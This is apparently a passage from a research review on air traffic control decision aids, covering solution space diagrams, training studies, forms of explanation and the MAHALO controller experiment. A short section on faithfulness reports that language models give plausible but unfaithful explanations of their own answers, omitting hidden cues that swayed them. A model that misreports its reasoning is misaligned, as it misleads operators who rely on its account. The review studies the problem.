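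With two aircraft, the controller can easily tell which one causes the wedge. In busy traffic the wedges overlap, and the controller may have to work out which aircraft each wedge belongs to. Borst and colleagues built a version in which clicking on a wedge highlights its aircraft and pointing at an aircraft highlights its wedge. The diagram's position on the screen also matters. Van Paassen and colleagues first put it in a separate panel, where participants sometimes lost track of which aircraft they had selected, and then moved it onto the radar picture.

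A more dangerous problem is that the display draws a sharp edge even when the broadcast positions behind it are wrong. Field studies cited by Borst and colleagues found errors of up to 7.5 miles, mostly along the aircraft's track. Suppose B's reported position lags 7.5 miles behind its real one. The software then calculates that A and B will pass 5.3 miles apart and draws A's arrow just outside the no-go zone, although the two aircraft are on course to collide. A controller might notice that the wedge no longer lines up with B on the radar, but the mismatch looks smaller the farther away B is.

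Small errors matter most near the edge of the no-go zone. Rahman and colleagues simulated drones, which typically need only 50 to 200 metres of separation, so ordinary navigation errors use up much more of the margin than they do for airliners. They compared two automatic methods of avoiding a conflict. One made the smallest velocity change that would take the drone out of the no-go zone. The other tried to increase the distance at the closest point of approach. With noisy data, the second method prevented more losses of separation, especially when the drones were closing slowly. An operator who moves the arrow only just into open space is in effect using the first method.

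The travel space has the same weakness. Klomp, Borst and Mulder (2014) developed measures of how well routes for two crossing aircraft would withstand random disturbances, and these measures captured information that the display did not show. An amber band helps, but it adds the same distance everywhere, even though some safe positions are more sensitive than others to a change of wind or a late turn.

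Controllers may also distrust a constraint display that disagrees with their other tools. In the late 1990s, the European research programme PHARE developed the Highly Interactive Problem Solver, which marked zones to avoid along an aircraft's planned route. The original aim was to offer automated solutions, but controllers opposed the idea. Klomp and colleagues report that the zones did not always match the controllers' own view of how serious a conflict was. The tool was also sometimes inconsistent with the conflict-detection software, and controllers came to distrust it.

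All these displays need something simple to draw. Heading and speed are two numbers, so they fit on a flat screen. Van Paassen and colleagues point out that the timing and tightness of a turn also affect the result, and that a display of every possible manoeuvre over time would have too many dimensions to draw. They keep the SSD simple by assuming that pilots turn in the customary way. For problems with more dimensions, designers can use several linked diagrams or let the operator try out a change and see its effect.

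For a process plant, a designer can draw the balances of mass and energy. Some other tasks have much less that can be drawn. If an aid recommends treating an approaching boat as hostile, the display could show how soon the boat could come within range, but no distance or speed separates hostile boats from harmless ones. The operator would see some limits on how to respond but very little about whether the recommendation was right.

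### Do novices learn the task from these displays?

Controllers need training before they can use a constraint display well. Borst and colleagues recruited only people who had already worked with the SSD, because such displays are not intuitive by default. A learner can use the SSD simply by moving the arrow out of the coloured zone, without asking why the zone is there. Van Paassen and colleagues observe that an operator who does only this might as well receive a command. In their experiments, however, pilots usually used the display to understand the conflict before acting.

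A stricter test is whether any of that understanding remains without the display. In *Exploring Short-Term Training Effects of Ecological Interfaces*, Borst, Visser and colleagues (2019) trained sixteen aerospace students in two groups. Both groups learned rules for five types of conflict, such as sending the slower of two crossing aircraft behind the faster one. One group also trained with the SSD, which shows that this rule works because there is usually more open space behind the faster aircraft. In an earlier account, *Ecological Approach to Train Air Traffic Control Novices*, Borst, Visser and colleagues add that the other group heard the same reasons as spoken tips, so the groups differed mainly in whether they could see them. On the second day, the researchers took the SSD away and, after some practice, tested everyone on an ordinary radar display. Each test conflict included a third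 aircraft, which made the learned rule a bad choice in two of the five.

The researchers excluded one outlier from each group, leaving seven students in each. No aircraft lost separation. The groups did not differ significantly in recognising conflicts, in choosing which aircraft to move and in which direction, or in how long they took. In one of the conflicts where the rule failed, three of the seven students without SSD training chose the wrong aircraft, compared with one of the seven who had it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

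The clearer difference was in efficiency. Students who had trained with the SSD added significantly fewer miles to the flights in four of the five conflicts. In the fifth, several of them sent aircraft back towards their destination too early and had to correct the course. This may be partly because the SSD does not show when it is safe to turn back.

The students also thought aloud, and two evaluators who did not know each student's group classified their reasoning. Students trained with the SSD began by weighing solutions against wider goals in 11 of 35 trials, compared with 4 of 35 in the other group. This fits the saving in miles, since a short route to the destination is one of those goals. But the classification depended on how well students put their thoughts into words, and nobody tested its reliability separately. The SSD group also tended to respond more slowly. Borst and colleagues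 suggest this may reflect greater attention to secondary goals, but they cannot rule out confusion at losing a display the students were used to.

The test came two days after training began, so it provides little evidence of lasting knowledge. In longer studies of process control, students worked with an ecological display for six months. According to Borst and colleagues' summary, students gained skill and knowledge, but some learned only superficially because they did not reflect on what the display showed. Those students had received no initial training, which is one reason participants in the Delft experiment were taught the rules alongside the diagram.

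Zohrevandi, Westin and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Effects of Ecological Visual Analytics Interfaces on Experts’ and Novices’ Decision-Making*, tested displays that add altitude and the time left before each conflict. Forty-five students answered ten questions about a traffic situation, once with one of two versions of the new display and once with a simplified conventional display. Among the 38 students in the analysis, the median number of errors fell from 5 with the conventional display to 1.5 with one new version, and from 4 to 1 with the other. Students also finished in little more than half the time with the new displays. Later, while resolving simulated conflicts on the conventional display, twelve students tried to move on with the least urgent conflict unsolved, but none of them tried to skip a conflict on the new displays.

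The students could see the new displays throughout those tasks, so the results show that the displays helped them read a situation but don't show whether they would retain that knowledge without the displays. Some questions were also about facts, such as vertical limits, that the conventional display did not show directly. On the two questions about how aircraft were approaching each other, such as head-on or with one catching up to the other, students generally did better with the conventional display. It showed the aircraft's relative positions directly, whereas students using the new displays had to picture those positions from the headings.

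## How does a system explain its own reasoning, and do people understand it?

The solution space diagram and the travel space show where aircraft A can go, but not how the system picked a 15-degree left turn. To explain the choice, a designer needs information from inside the algorithm, such as a setting, a score or a record of the options it tried. Only some algorithms keep this information in a form that people can read.

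### Six explanations of one turn

Suppose the system plans the whole detour and considers turns in steps of 5 degrees. It gives each option 20 penalty points for every mile the CPA falls short of a 7-mile target, plus one point for every three seconds of delay. The option with the lowest total becomes the advisory. The weights are invented, but the separations and delays follow from the geometry of A and B.

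| Turn | CPA | Delay | Points for separation | Points for delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left 10° | 4.9 miles | 9 s | 42 | 3 | 45 |
| Left 15° | 7.4 miles | 21 s | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Left 20° | 9.8 miles | 39 s | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Right 15° | 5.7 miles | 21 s | 26 | 7 | 33 |

A designer could explain the winning turn in at least six ways.

| Form | Sample | What the algorithm must supply |
|---|---|---|
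| Goal or target value | "Target separation: 7 miles" | A setting that it really uses |
| Textual rationale | "Turning left 15° takes A behind B with 7.4 miles of separation and costs 21 seconds" | The values that decided the choice |
| Contrastive answer | "Left and not right, because a right turn would bring A within 5.7 miles of B" | The rejected option's scores, split by objective |
| Counterfactual answer | "If the target rose to 7.7 miles, the advice would change to 20° left" | A way to rerun it with different inputs |
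| Feature heat map | Bars for B's position (50%), A's heading (30%) and the point where A rejoins its route (20%) | The sensitivity of its output to each input |
| Picture of the options searched | A map of every turn it tried, shaded by score | A record of the search |

The target value is the easiest to provide. A controller who knows it can see why the system didn't choose the 10-degree turn, but still has to work out the separation for a right turn to see why the system chose left.

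A contrastive explanation gives the controller the reason for choosing one option instead of another. Berning, drawing on research in the social sciences, notes that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, show how to generate such explanations for a ship's collision avoidance system. Their planner scores possible changes of course and speed on seven costs, including collision risk, compliance with the rules of navigation and deviation from the planned course. The software takes the best route of another type, such as a turn to port, and subtracts each of its costs from the matching cost of the chosen route. It then picks the cost on which the chosen route improves most, converts it into a measure a mariner would recognise, such as passing distance, and inserts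 that into a prepared sentence.

Applied to the aircraft, this method would compare the left turns of 15 and 10 degrees and report that the larger turn is 42 points better on separation. It would leave out the 12 seconds of extra delay, because the method covers only objectives on which the chosen route did better. The omission hardly matters when the totals are 7 and 45, but in a close decision a controller would probably want to know the other option's advantages. The method also needs a total made up of separate costs that each mean something to the operator, which is one reason Jose and colleagues chose this planner.

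A counterfactual answer gives the smallest change that would have produced different advice, so it shows how close the system was to advising something else. In the example, the target would have to rise from 7 miles to about 7.7. If 7.1 had been enough, the controller would know that a slightly different setting would have changed the advice. Some counterfactuals are useless because they involve impossible changes. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) describes software that explains cyberattack alerts on drone networks and avoids this problem by restricting the changes to values that occur in the data. The software also reports when no valid counterfactual is available.

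Neural networks are harder to explain because they have no list of costs to compare. Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, trained a network to steer one simulated aircraft around a circular no-fly zone. At each step, the network estimates the future reward for turning 5 degrees left, going straight or turning 5 degrees right, and the aircraft takes the option with the highest estimate. A bar chart then shows how sensitive that estimate is to each of six inputs:

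saliency = ∂Q_max / ∂s

Here Q_max is the highest estimate and s is the set of inputs. In a sample flight, the bars for the no-fly zone's position were tallest while the aircraft was passing it, and the bars for the target were tallest later.

That looks sensible, but the chart doesn't quite explain the turn. If moving the zone slightly changed the estimates for left, straight and right by the same amount, its bar would be tall even though it had no influence on which way to turn. To explain why the aircraft went left and not right, the chart would have to show the sensitivity of the difference between those two estimates. The zone also stayed in the same place in the simulation, so the network had no chance to learn what difference its position makes. Mehmeti and colleagues did not test the chart with controllers. (ARTIMATION's heat map showed trajectories, not inputs.)

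Software has to save the options it searches before it can draw them. Zou (2025) found in *Transparent Path Planning For Uncrewed Air Traffic Management*, a doctoral dissertation from Delft, that extracting every branch during the search could slow path-planning algorithms considerably. Saving only the necessary data and drawing the branches afterwards slowed them by less than 20%. The drawings also revealed faults. In one case, a rounding error made an algorithm miss the corner of an obstacle and therefore the shortest path. Zou writes that this error would have been almost impossible to find without the drawing.

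A display can also show just one step of the reasoning. The two Project Bluebird agents highlight the aircraft they treat as relevant to a decision. When Hawk, the simpler of the two, highlighted a flight called TomJet, controllers could see that it was responding to the risk of a faster aircraft catching up from behind. The difference in speed was only 12 knots, or one mile every five minutes, so they judged Hawk too cautious. The other agent, Falcon, optimises the plans of several aircraft together and displays them all. Procter and colleagues report that controllers saw the benefit of complete plans but found Falcon harder to interpret.

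### Can a good explanation be false?

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the system reached its answer. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that researchers have long distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, which is roughly whether the explanation sounds convincing.

Suppose a cruder system looks only at the first turn, tries left before right, and stops at the first option that gives 7 miles of separation. It advises 15 degrees left. A separate text generator, which receives only the traffic picture and the advisory, writes, "Left, to pass behind the northbound aircraft." Passing behind is good practice, and the text describes the geometry correctly, but the system chose left because it tried left first and found enough separation. A controller who believes the explanation will expect the system to pass behind other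 aircraft in future. If B later approaches from the north instead, a left turn takes A ahead of B, and the system still advises left.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes testing explanations with cases like this second one. An observer sees a model's answer, with or without its explanation, and predicts what the model will do in a similar case. A faithful explanation should improve the predictions, whereas the one about passing behind would make them worse. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) tests faithfulness by comparing the parts of the input that most affect a language model's answer with the parts its explanation mentions. It reports that explanations can be plausible but unfaithful, and warns that such explanations can make users overconfident in the model.

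This problem is less likely when software fills in sentences from logged scores, as in the ship planner. Those sentences can leave things out, but their numbers come from the calculation itself. Language models have no such safeguard when they explain their own answers. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises experiments in which hidden cues swayed models' answers, but the models often did not mention them in their stated reasoning.

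Zhao, Yue and Wang (2026), in *Task-Conditional Faithfulness Auditing of Multimodal LLMs for Grid Diagnosis*, tested whether language models accurately report which evidence they rely on in a safety-critical field. Three models diagnosed problems in simulated power grids and reported how much they had relied on the network layout, the measurements and the written incident report. The researchers then removed one source at a time to see which removals changed the answer. They compared both the models' reports and their behaviour with a preset standard for which evidence each task required. When the incident text gave the answer away or contradicted the other evidence, the reports matched the standard slightly better than the behaviour did, by 0.024 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The reports therefore made the models' use of evidence look slightly better than it was. No operators took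 part, so the study doesn't show whether they would have noticed the difference.

### Berning's experiment

An explanation can be faithful but too hard to follow. Berning showed people the search behind the Flexibility Metric, the grid-based algorithm that proposes waypoints, and tested whether they could learn how it chooses.

The display had four levels. Level 0 showed the travel space and the proposed route, and Level 3 showed everything. Berning added the remaining information in two orders, one following the algorithm's steps (bottom-up) and the other starting from the reasons for its choice (top-down).

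| Level | Bottom-up | Top-down |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Travel space and proposed route | The same |
| 1 | Adds the grid, heading limits, time steps and cells evaluated | Adds the workable cells, shaded by cost |
| 2 | Adds cells ruled out by traffic or delay | Adds cells ruled out by traffic or delay |
| 3 | Adds the shading by cost | Adds the grid, heading limits, time steps and cells evaluated |

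The ten participants were students and staff from Delft's aerospace faculty, not working controllers. Each saw five frozen traffic situations in both orders, rotated to make them harder to recognise the second time. Half started with the bottom-up order and half with the top-down order. Each situation tested a different feature of the algorithm, such as its cell size or the delay it allowed.

Participants answered the same multiple-choice questions at every level. The first was about where or how the algorithm was sending the aircraft. The others were about which strategy it was using, why it had not considered one point, and which settings would have to change to make another point feasible. Participants had three minutes at Level 0 and 90 seconds at each later level. Berning measured actual understanding by the share of correct answers, and perceived understanding by participants' confidence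 in each answer, from 0 to 100. Participants could choose "cannot answer", which counted as incorrect. Berning reversed the confidence ratings for these answers, so that being certain of not knowing counted as low confidence.

Everyone answered the first question correctly at every level. For the other three questions, Berning used a Friedman test, which ranks the levels for each participant and measures how closely the rankings agree. All six results were significant at p < .01.

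| Question | Correct answers, χ²(3) | Confidence, χ²(3) | Significant differences between the orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which strategy? | 27.70 | 30.00 | Top-down: more correct answers at Level 1, higher confidence at Levels 1 and 2 |
| Why not Point A? | 29.48 | 29.51 | None |
| Which settings would have to change? | 29.27 | 30.00 | Bottom-up: more correct answers and higher confidence at Levels 1 and 2 |

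With ten participants and four levels, the highest possible value is 30, so every participant's average confidence rose at every level on two of the questions. Accuracy generally rose with it. Between Levels 0 and 2, both measures improved significantly on all three questions. Between Levels 1 and 3, both improved significantly on the first two questions, but only confidence did on the question about settings (p = .003).

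Part of this improvement may have come from practice, since everyone saw the levels in ascending order and answered the same questions at each one. Comparing the two orders gives better evidence that the information itself helped. At Level 1, participants in both orders had spent the same time on the task, but those who saw the costs did better on strategy (p = .016), and those who saw the grid and limits did better on settings (p = .020). Participants apparently did best on questions about what the display had already shown them. This doesn't show that either order is better for teaching the algorithm in general, and equal numbers of participants preferred each for the experiment.

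Participants were still learning during the measured trials, since both groups worked faster in whichever order came second. They also concentrated so hard on the algorithm that they didn't take in the overall traffic situation, which a working controller would have to do.

The experiment measured understanding but not acceptance, because participants never had to accept or reject a route. Someone who correctly identified the strategy as "shortest path" might still have preferred a route with a wider margin.

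### Zou's six levels

Zou ran a larger study with forty people who knew little about path planning, again staff and students from Delft. Half studied Theta*, which searches a grid and then straightens the path wherever there is a clear line of sight. The other half studied Informed RRT*, which grows a branching tree of routes through randomly chosen points. Zou expected the random method to be harder to understand.

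Zou designed six levels, numbered 0 to 5, but dropped level 0, which showed only the final path, because it made the sessions too long in trials. Participants could add and remove obstacles to see how the path changed. At each level they answered the same eight questions about how the algorithm worked, such as whether it always finds the same path, and rated their confidence. With twenty people in each group, this gave 160 answers per level.

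| Level | What it adds | Theta*: right / wrong / unable to answer | Informed RRT*: right / wrong / unable to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Final path and limits of the search | 51 / 76 / 33 | 75 / 59 / 26 |
| 2 | Grid or random points | 67 / 76 / 17 | 85 / 55 / 20 |
| 3 | Points explored and their costs | 71 / 77 / 12 | 91 / 56 / 13 |
| 4 | Tree of routes searched | 78 / 76 / 6 | 98 / 56 / 6 |
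| 5 | Animation of the search | 87 / 70 / 3 | 101 / 56 / 3 |

Understanding rose with the level of transparency. The share of correct answers went from 32% to 54% for Theta* and from 47% to 63% for Informed RRT*, and the differences between levels were significant in both groups. But the number of wrong answers hardly changed, because the extra information mainly reduced the number of questions that people felt unable to answer. Average confidence rose from about 58 to 75 out of 100 for Theta* and from 57 to 73 for Informed RRT*, for both right and wrong answers. People who studied Theta* with every level visible were therefore fairly confident but got almost half the answers wrong.

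More information sometimes led to fewer correct answers on individual questions. When asked what kind of points the algorithm explores, six of the twenty people in the Theta* group answered correctly at Level 3, but only one did at Level 4. Theta* explores single points, but the display coloured whole grid squares, which led people to think that it explored regions. In the Informed RRT* group, correct answers to a question about the search tree fell from twelve at Level 1 to seven at Level 3, then rose to fifteen at Level 4, which showed the tree.

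Zou attributes much of the confusion to behaviour that people did not expect and the display did not explain. Theta* draws paths that cut across its grid, so the grid puzzled people when it appeared at Level 2. The search always continues from the point with the lowest estimated total cost, but the display did not make this clear, and in the animation the search seemed to jump around at random. The scattered points of Informed RRT* made its random strategy obvious. Contrary to Zou's prediction, people understood Informed RRT* significantly better than Theta* (p = .004).

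Here too, everyone saw the levels in ascending order, so the study cannot separate the effect of the information from that of practice. Like Berning's experiment, it measured understanding, not acceptance. Zou deliberately left out trust and task performance, and used a separate drone traffic simulation to study how operators use such information.

More detail also takes more effort to absorb. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, studied explanations of an agent's reward function, the rule that scores how desirable each situation is. They simplified it by grouping situations with similar rewards. An air traffic display might similarly sort turns into "too close", "tight" and "comfortable" instead of scoring each one. To find the best groups, they maximised

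I(Y;Z) − β I(X;Z)

I(Y;Z) measures how much information the groups carry about the rewards, and I(X;Z) measures how much detail they retain about the situations. A larger β produces simpler explanations. In experiments on two tasks, more complex explanations were associated with higher workload. Explanations that lost more information about the rewards were associated with poorer understanding in both tasks on one measure, but in only one task on the other.

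The ship study points to a similar trade-off, although only four experienced officers took part. They found contrastive explanations valuable in complex encounters with several vessels, but these could increase their workload. Jose and colleagues suggest that future displays might show such explanations only on demand or in certain situations.

### Explanations written by language models

Language models can put explanations into fluent prose, but few studies have tested these explanations on people doing operational tasks. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine models with a human controller and concluded that the models often sounded like controllers without making correct decisions. Giving the models an example transcript made eight of them sound more like the controller, but did not improve their scores from an automated judge.

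*SCOPE* (2026) directly tested written explanations from a system that detects and explains mistakes pilots make when repeating instructions back to the controller. Two other language models rated the accuracy of the explanations at 4.66 and 4.81 out of 5. Those scores suggest that the text described the mistakes well, but they don't show that it reflected how the system had detected them or that controllers would have found it useful.

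Nguyen and colleagues asked 57 participants, all with some experience of AI or machine learning, to check 20 alerts from a program that detects cyberattacks on drones. Fourteen of the alerts were right and six were wrong. One group saw only the program's verdicts, a second also had a dashboard of charts and analyses, and a third could question a language model that ran the same analyses and summarised the results in prose. The two groups with explanations gave similar ratings for understanding, averaging 3.68 with the dashboard and 3.78 with the language model, but differed more in their decisions.

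| Measure | Verdict only | Dashboard | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that matched the program's verdict | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Correct first judgements kept when the program was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |

All three measures differed significantly across the groups, but the reported tests did not compare the dashboard and the language model directly. Both kinds of explanation helped people make better decisions than the verdict alone. They also made people more likely to abandon a correct judgement when the program was wrong, and the language model's users did this most often. They made the right decision 71% of the time, while accepting every verdict would have given them 70%.

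## Did air traffic controllers accept more advice when it was explained?

MAHALO, the European project on machine-learning advice, tested this with working controllers and found no sign that explanations increased acceptance. The controllers saw each advisory as a bare heading line, a line with a solution space diagram (SSD), or a line with the diagram and a written explanation. Westin and colleagues found no significant main effect of display type on acceptance, which tended to be lower with more explanation. But the experiment was small, and its test of acceptance could not separate the effect of the explanations from that of the advice, so it doesn't rule out an effect in either direction.

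### The two sessions

The team ran its simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden between December 2021 and April 2022. Data from two controllers were faulty, which left 18 in Italy, with an average of 21 years' experience, and 14 in Sweden, with an average of 16.5. Later project summaries give 35 or 36 participants. The figure of 36 may include everyone who did the first session, because the team's training data contain 1,296 solutions, or 36 for each of 36 people.

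In that first session, controllers solved six traffic situations six times each, for a total of 36 conflicts, without advice. Every situation contained one pair of aircraft at the same altitude whose closest point of approach (CPA) would be zero, so the starting geometry did not favour passing on either side. The team rotated the sector between repetitions to stop controllers recognising the conflicts. Each run showed five minutes of traffic at double speed.

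Four to six weeks later, the same controllers supervised a software agent that handled the routine work, such as accepting flights into the sector and clearing them to climb. When the agent detected a conflict, it proposed a new heading for one aircraft. The team used only two of the six situations, with aircraft converging at 68 degrees in one and 134 degrees in the other. Each situation came up nine times, once for every combination of three displays and three sources of advice. The order varied between controllers.

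*Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, an early account by Bonelli, Borst and colleagues, calls the three displays baseline, domain transparency and agent transparency. The last label is slightly misleading because the text stating the system's target CPA always appeared with the diagram, so the experiment cannot show the effect of the text alone.

### Whose solution was it?

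The team varied the source of the advice because it expected controllers to respond better to solutions like their own. Group advice imitated the solutions of the controllers as a whole, personal advice imitated those of the individual controller, and optimised advice was not based on their habits.

The group advice came from a neural network trained on 128-by-64-pixel images of the SSD. For each conflict in the first session, the network learned to predict which of sixteen bands the controller's heading change fell into. A 15-degree right turn, for example, belonged to the band from 11 to 15 degrees. The Italian version learned from 720 solutions and the Swedish version from all 1,296, including the Italian ones.

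The method came from *Conformal automation for air traffic control using convolutional neural networks*, in which van Rooijen, Ellerbroek and colleagues trained a separate network for each of twelve novices. These networks predicted the novices' choices better than networks trained on everyone's data. The MAHALO team tried to do the same for its controllers, but 36 conflicts per person were too few for the networks to learn reliably. The team instead built each personal model from patterns it found in that controller's solutions.

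Those patterns were often weak. The team had only six solutions per controller for each conflict, and most controllers varied the aircraft they turned, the direction or the separation they achieved. Suppose a controller turned aircraft A right three times and left twice, and turned aircraft B once. A personal model that advised turning A right would match only half of this controller's solutions. Bonelli and colleagues describe the personal advice as an exact replay of the controller's earlier solution, but both the 2022 paper and CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project's official summary, say that the team constructed that advice.

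All three sources also advised only one heading change, for one aircraft. According to CORDIS, this did not suit controllers who would have turned both aircraft slightly. It also did not suit those who would have changed an aircraft's altitude, so some personal advice could not have matched the controller it was meant to imitate.

The team based the optimised advice on an existing method of avoiding conflicts that treats aircraft like electric charges, so that other traffic repels an aircraft and its destination attracts it. A second program learned by trial and error how much separation this method should aim for and how far ahead it should look, to prevent losses of separation while keeping detours short. The team gave this program different options in the two countries, and its advice differed greatly between them.

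| Optimised advice | Italy | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Target CPA, 68-degree conflict | 6.6 miles | 10.7 miles |
| Target CPA, 134-degree conflict | 7.7 miles | 10.5 miles |
| Time of advice | 20 seconds into the run | 96 to 114 seconds into the run |
| Compared with most personal models | Earlier, with a tighter margin | Later, with a wider margin |

Controllers who rejected the idea behind the optimised advice were objecting to different manoeuvres in the two simulations. The Italian controllers were shown an early turn of about 15 degrees with a modest margin, while the Swedish controllers were shown a late turn that left more than twice the legal minimum separation. Westin and colleagues therefore analysed the simulations separately.

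### Did the displays change what controllers did?

The team ranked each response by how much of the advisory the controller kept. Controllers could accept it as given, change the heading by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way, or give an altitude instruction instead. The Swedish controllers could also reject the advisory and move the other aircraft, but the Italian controllers could not. The Italian responses may therefore overstate how acceptable the advice was to controllers who wanted to move the other aircraft.

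The team used a Friedman test because ranks do not suit an ordinary analysis of variance. The test shows whether controllers' responses differed among the nine combinations of display and source, but it does not estimate the separate effects of display and source or their interaction. Responses differed in three of the four cases. The table also gives Kendall's W, calculated for this report from the test results, which ranges from 0 (no agreement among the controllers' rankings) to 1 (identical rankings).

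| Conflict | Friedman test, χ²(8) | Kendall's W | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68 degrees | 25.49 (p = .001) | 0.18 | Accepted optimised advice as given, nudged personal and group advice |
| Italy, 134 degrees | Not significant | Not available | No clear pattern |
| Sweden, 68 degrees | 30.17 (p < .001) | 0.27 | Accepted personal advice as given, often nudged optimised advice, nudged or adjusted group advice |
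| Sweden, 134 degrees | 21.67 (p = .006) | 0.19 | Accepted personal and group advice as given, often nudged or adjusted optimised advice |

None of these results shows whether explanation affected acceptance. The test could be significant even if controllers preferred one source of advice and ignored the explanations completely. The follow-up comparisons that Westin and colleagues report don't settle the question either, because they compare sources of advice under the same display. For example, with the bare line, Swedish controllers facing the 68-degree conflict accepted optimised advice more fully than group advice (p = .004). Testing the effect of explanation requires comparing displays, with the source held constant or averaged out.

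The conclusion that transparency had no main effect therefore rests on the four measures that the team could analyse factor by factor: agreement, workload, response time and the difference between the advisory's target CPA and the CPA the controller achieved. The team tested each measure for two conflicts in each of two countries, and none of the sixteen tests found a significant effect of the display.

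Westin and colleagues say that the results tended to go against their prediction, with acceptance and agreement sometimes highest when controllers saw only the line. They don't give acceptance rates for the three displays, so the size of this tendency is unknown. The tendency is a reason to doubt that explanations raise acceptance, but it is not good evidence that they lower it.

The display had no significant effect on response time either, although the third display gave controllers more to read. They may have read the text quickly, or they may have decided without it. Eye movements could help distinguish these possibilities. According to MAHALO's *SIM2B data collection completed*, the team recorded them during the last Swedish sessions, but the 2022 paper reports no eye-movement results.

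### The source of the advice mattered more

The source of the advice had clearer effects, but they varied between conflicts. In the Italian 68-degree conflict, controllers agreed more with optimised advice than with personal advice (p = .028) or group advice (p = .021). In the Swedish 68-degree conflict, personal and optimised advice both did better than group advice. In the Swedish 134-degree conflict, controllers agreed much less with optimised advice than with the other two.

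The changes controllers made in the Italian 68-degree conflict fit their ratings. On average, they ended up 0.54 miles from the separation that the optimised advice aimed for, compared with 1.62 miles for personal advice and 1.52 for group advice. In Sweden, controllers facing the 68-degree conflict agreed significantly more with optimised advice than with group advice, but they changed the separation in the optimised advice by more, 2.02 miles compared with 1.45. The difference in miles was not significant, but a controller can think an advisory sensible and still want a different margin.

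Personal advice should have looked familiar to controllers, so the team asked them whether the system had solved the conflict the way they would have. In Sweden, personal advice scored well. In the Italian 68-degree conflict, controllers rated it as less like their own solution than the optimised advice, and this difference was significant with the bare line (p = .005). The personal models evidently failed to capture what controllers wanted in that conflict, so the poor response to them is weak evidence about personalisation.

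This failure also weakens the test of explanation. The team expected explanations to help most when the advice differed from the controller's own solution. To test this, they needed some advice that reliably matched the controller's solution and some that reliably differed, but the three sources did not provide both in every conflict.

### Did controllers feel that they understood the advice better?

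Controllers rated how well they understood why the system had suggested each solution, on a scale from 1 to 6. Ratings differed significantly across the nine combinations in both Swedish conflicts, but again the Friedman test doesn't show which factor was responsible. The interquartile range of the Swedish ratings is more informative.

| Conflict and source | Line only | Line and SSD | Line, SSD and text |
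|---|---|---|---|
| 68 degrees, personal | 5 to 6 | 6 to 6 | 4.8 to 6 |
| 68 degrees, group | 3 to 6 | 3 to 5.3 | 3 to 5.3 |
| 68 degrees, optimised | 5 to 6 | 3.8 to 6 | 5 to 6 |
| 134 degrees, personal | 5 to 6 | 5 to 6 | 5 to 6 |
| 134 degrees, group | 5 to 6 | 5 to 6 | 5 to 6 |
| 134 degrees, optimised | 3.8 to 6 | 4 to 6 | 3 to 5.3 |

In four of the six rows, most controllers were already near the top of the scale when they saw only a line, so an explanation could hardly have raised those scores. They knew how to solve a conflict between two aircraft and could often guess why someone would turn one of them.

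The ratings in the other two rows had more room to rise, but they did not rise either. Group advice in the 68-degree conflict and optimised advice in the 134-degree conflict remained the hardest to understand, even with the full explanation, and were also the advice controllers agreed with least in each conflict. Perhaps some controllers rated the advice as hard to understand because they saw no good reason for it. A controller who reads that the system is aiming for 10.5 miles knows what it is doing, but may still not understand why anyone would want that much distance.

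### One interaction, and how much to make of it

In the Italian 134-degree conflict, controllers' agreement with group advice rose as the display went from the bare line to the full explanation, while their agreement with personal and optimised advice fell (display-by-source interaction, F(4,68) = 3.57, p = .011).

Follow-up contrasts gave F(1,17) = 6.45 (p = .021) for personal advice and F(1,17) = 10.96 (p = .004) for optimised advice. Such contrasts normally compare one change with another. If these did, they show that agreement with group advice changed differently from agreement with personal and optimised advice, but not that the fall in agreement with personal advice was reliable by itself.

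This fall is puzzling. Westin and colleagues suggest that explanations help controllers notice when the system's target separation differs from their own preference. Personal advice should have differed least, so by this account a fuller explanation should have increased its acceptance. The fall would make sense if the personal models missed the controllers' preferences in this conflict too, but then the advice should not be called personal.

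The interaction could also be due to chance. If the team tested all four measures in both conflicts and both countries, it ran sixteen tests for an interaction and found one. If there were no real interactions and the tests were independent, at least one p-value of .011 or lower would still appear about 16% of the time. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European partnership that funded the project, describes the link between the source of the advice and transparency as a trend without statistical significance. That doesn't match the p-value in the 2022 paper, but the caution is reasonable for a result that appeared on one measure in one conflict.

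### Controllers who preferred a different margin

Controllers tended to fall into two clusters based on how much separation they left between aircraft in the first session. For each conflict, the team therefore split them in half by how far their usual separation was from the target of the optimised advice, and compared how the "closer" and "farther" halves responded to that advice.

The differences were clearest in the 134-degree conflict when controllers had the full explanation. In Italy, the median controller in the closer half did not change the advised separation, while the median controller in the farther half changed it by 2.57 miles (p < .001). In Sweden, the median changes were 1.05 miles in the closer half and 3.24 miles in the farther half (p = .038). Both Swedish halves reduced the separation, as one would expect from advice with a 10.5-mile target.

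The closer half also accepted the advice more fully in the Italian 134-degree conflict (U = 13, p = .014). The U statistic is based on pairing every controller in one half with every controller in the other, which gives 81 pairs here. A U of 13 means the closer controller accepted more of the advice in about 84% of those pairs, counting each tie as half a pair. That is a large difference, but each half had only nine controllers.

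Some controllers in different halves barely differed in their preferences. For this conflict, everyone in the closer half usually left a separation within 1.0 mile of the target, and everyone in the farther half usually left one more than 1.1 miles from it. Splitting controllers this way normally makes a real relationship harder to detect, so it is a reason to analyse the distances themselves, not to dismiss the result.

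The number of comparisons is a bigger concern. Seven measures, three displays and four combinations of conflict and country allow 84 tests. If preferences made no difference, about 4 of the 84 would be significant by chance. The team found 11, one of them borderline (p = .050). If the tests were independent, 11 or more would occur by chance well under 1% of the time. But they were not independent, because a controller who disliked an advisory would probably change it, disagree with it and rate it as unfamiliar. A single chance difference between the halves could therefore produce several significant results.

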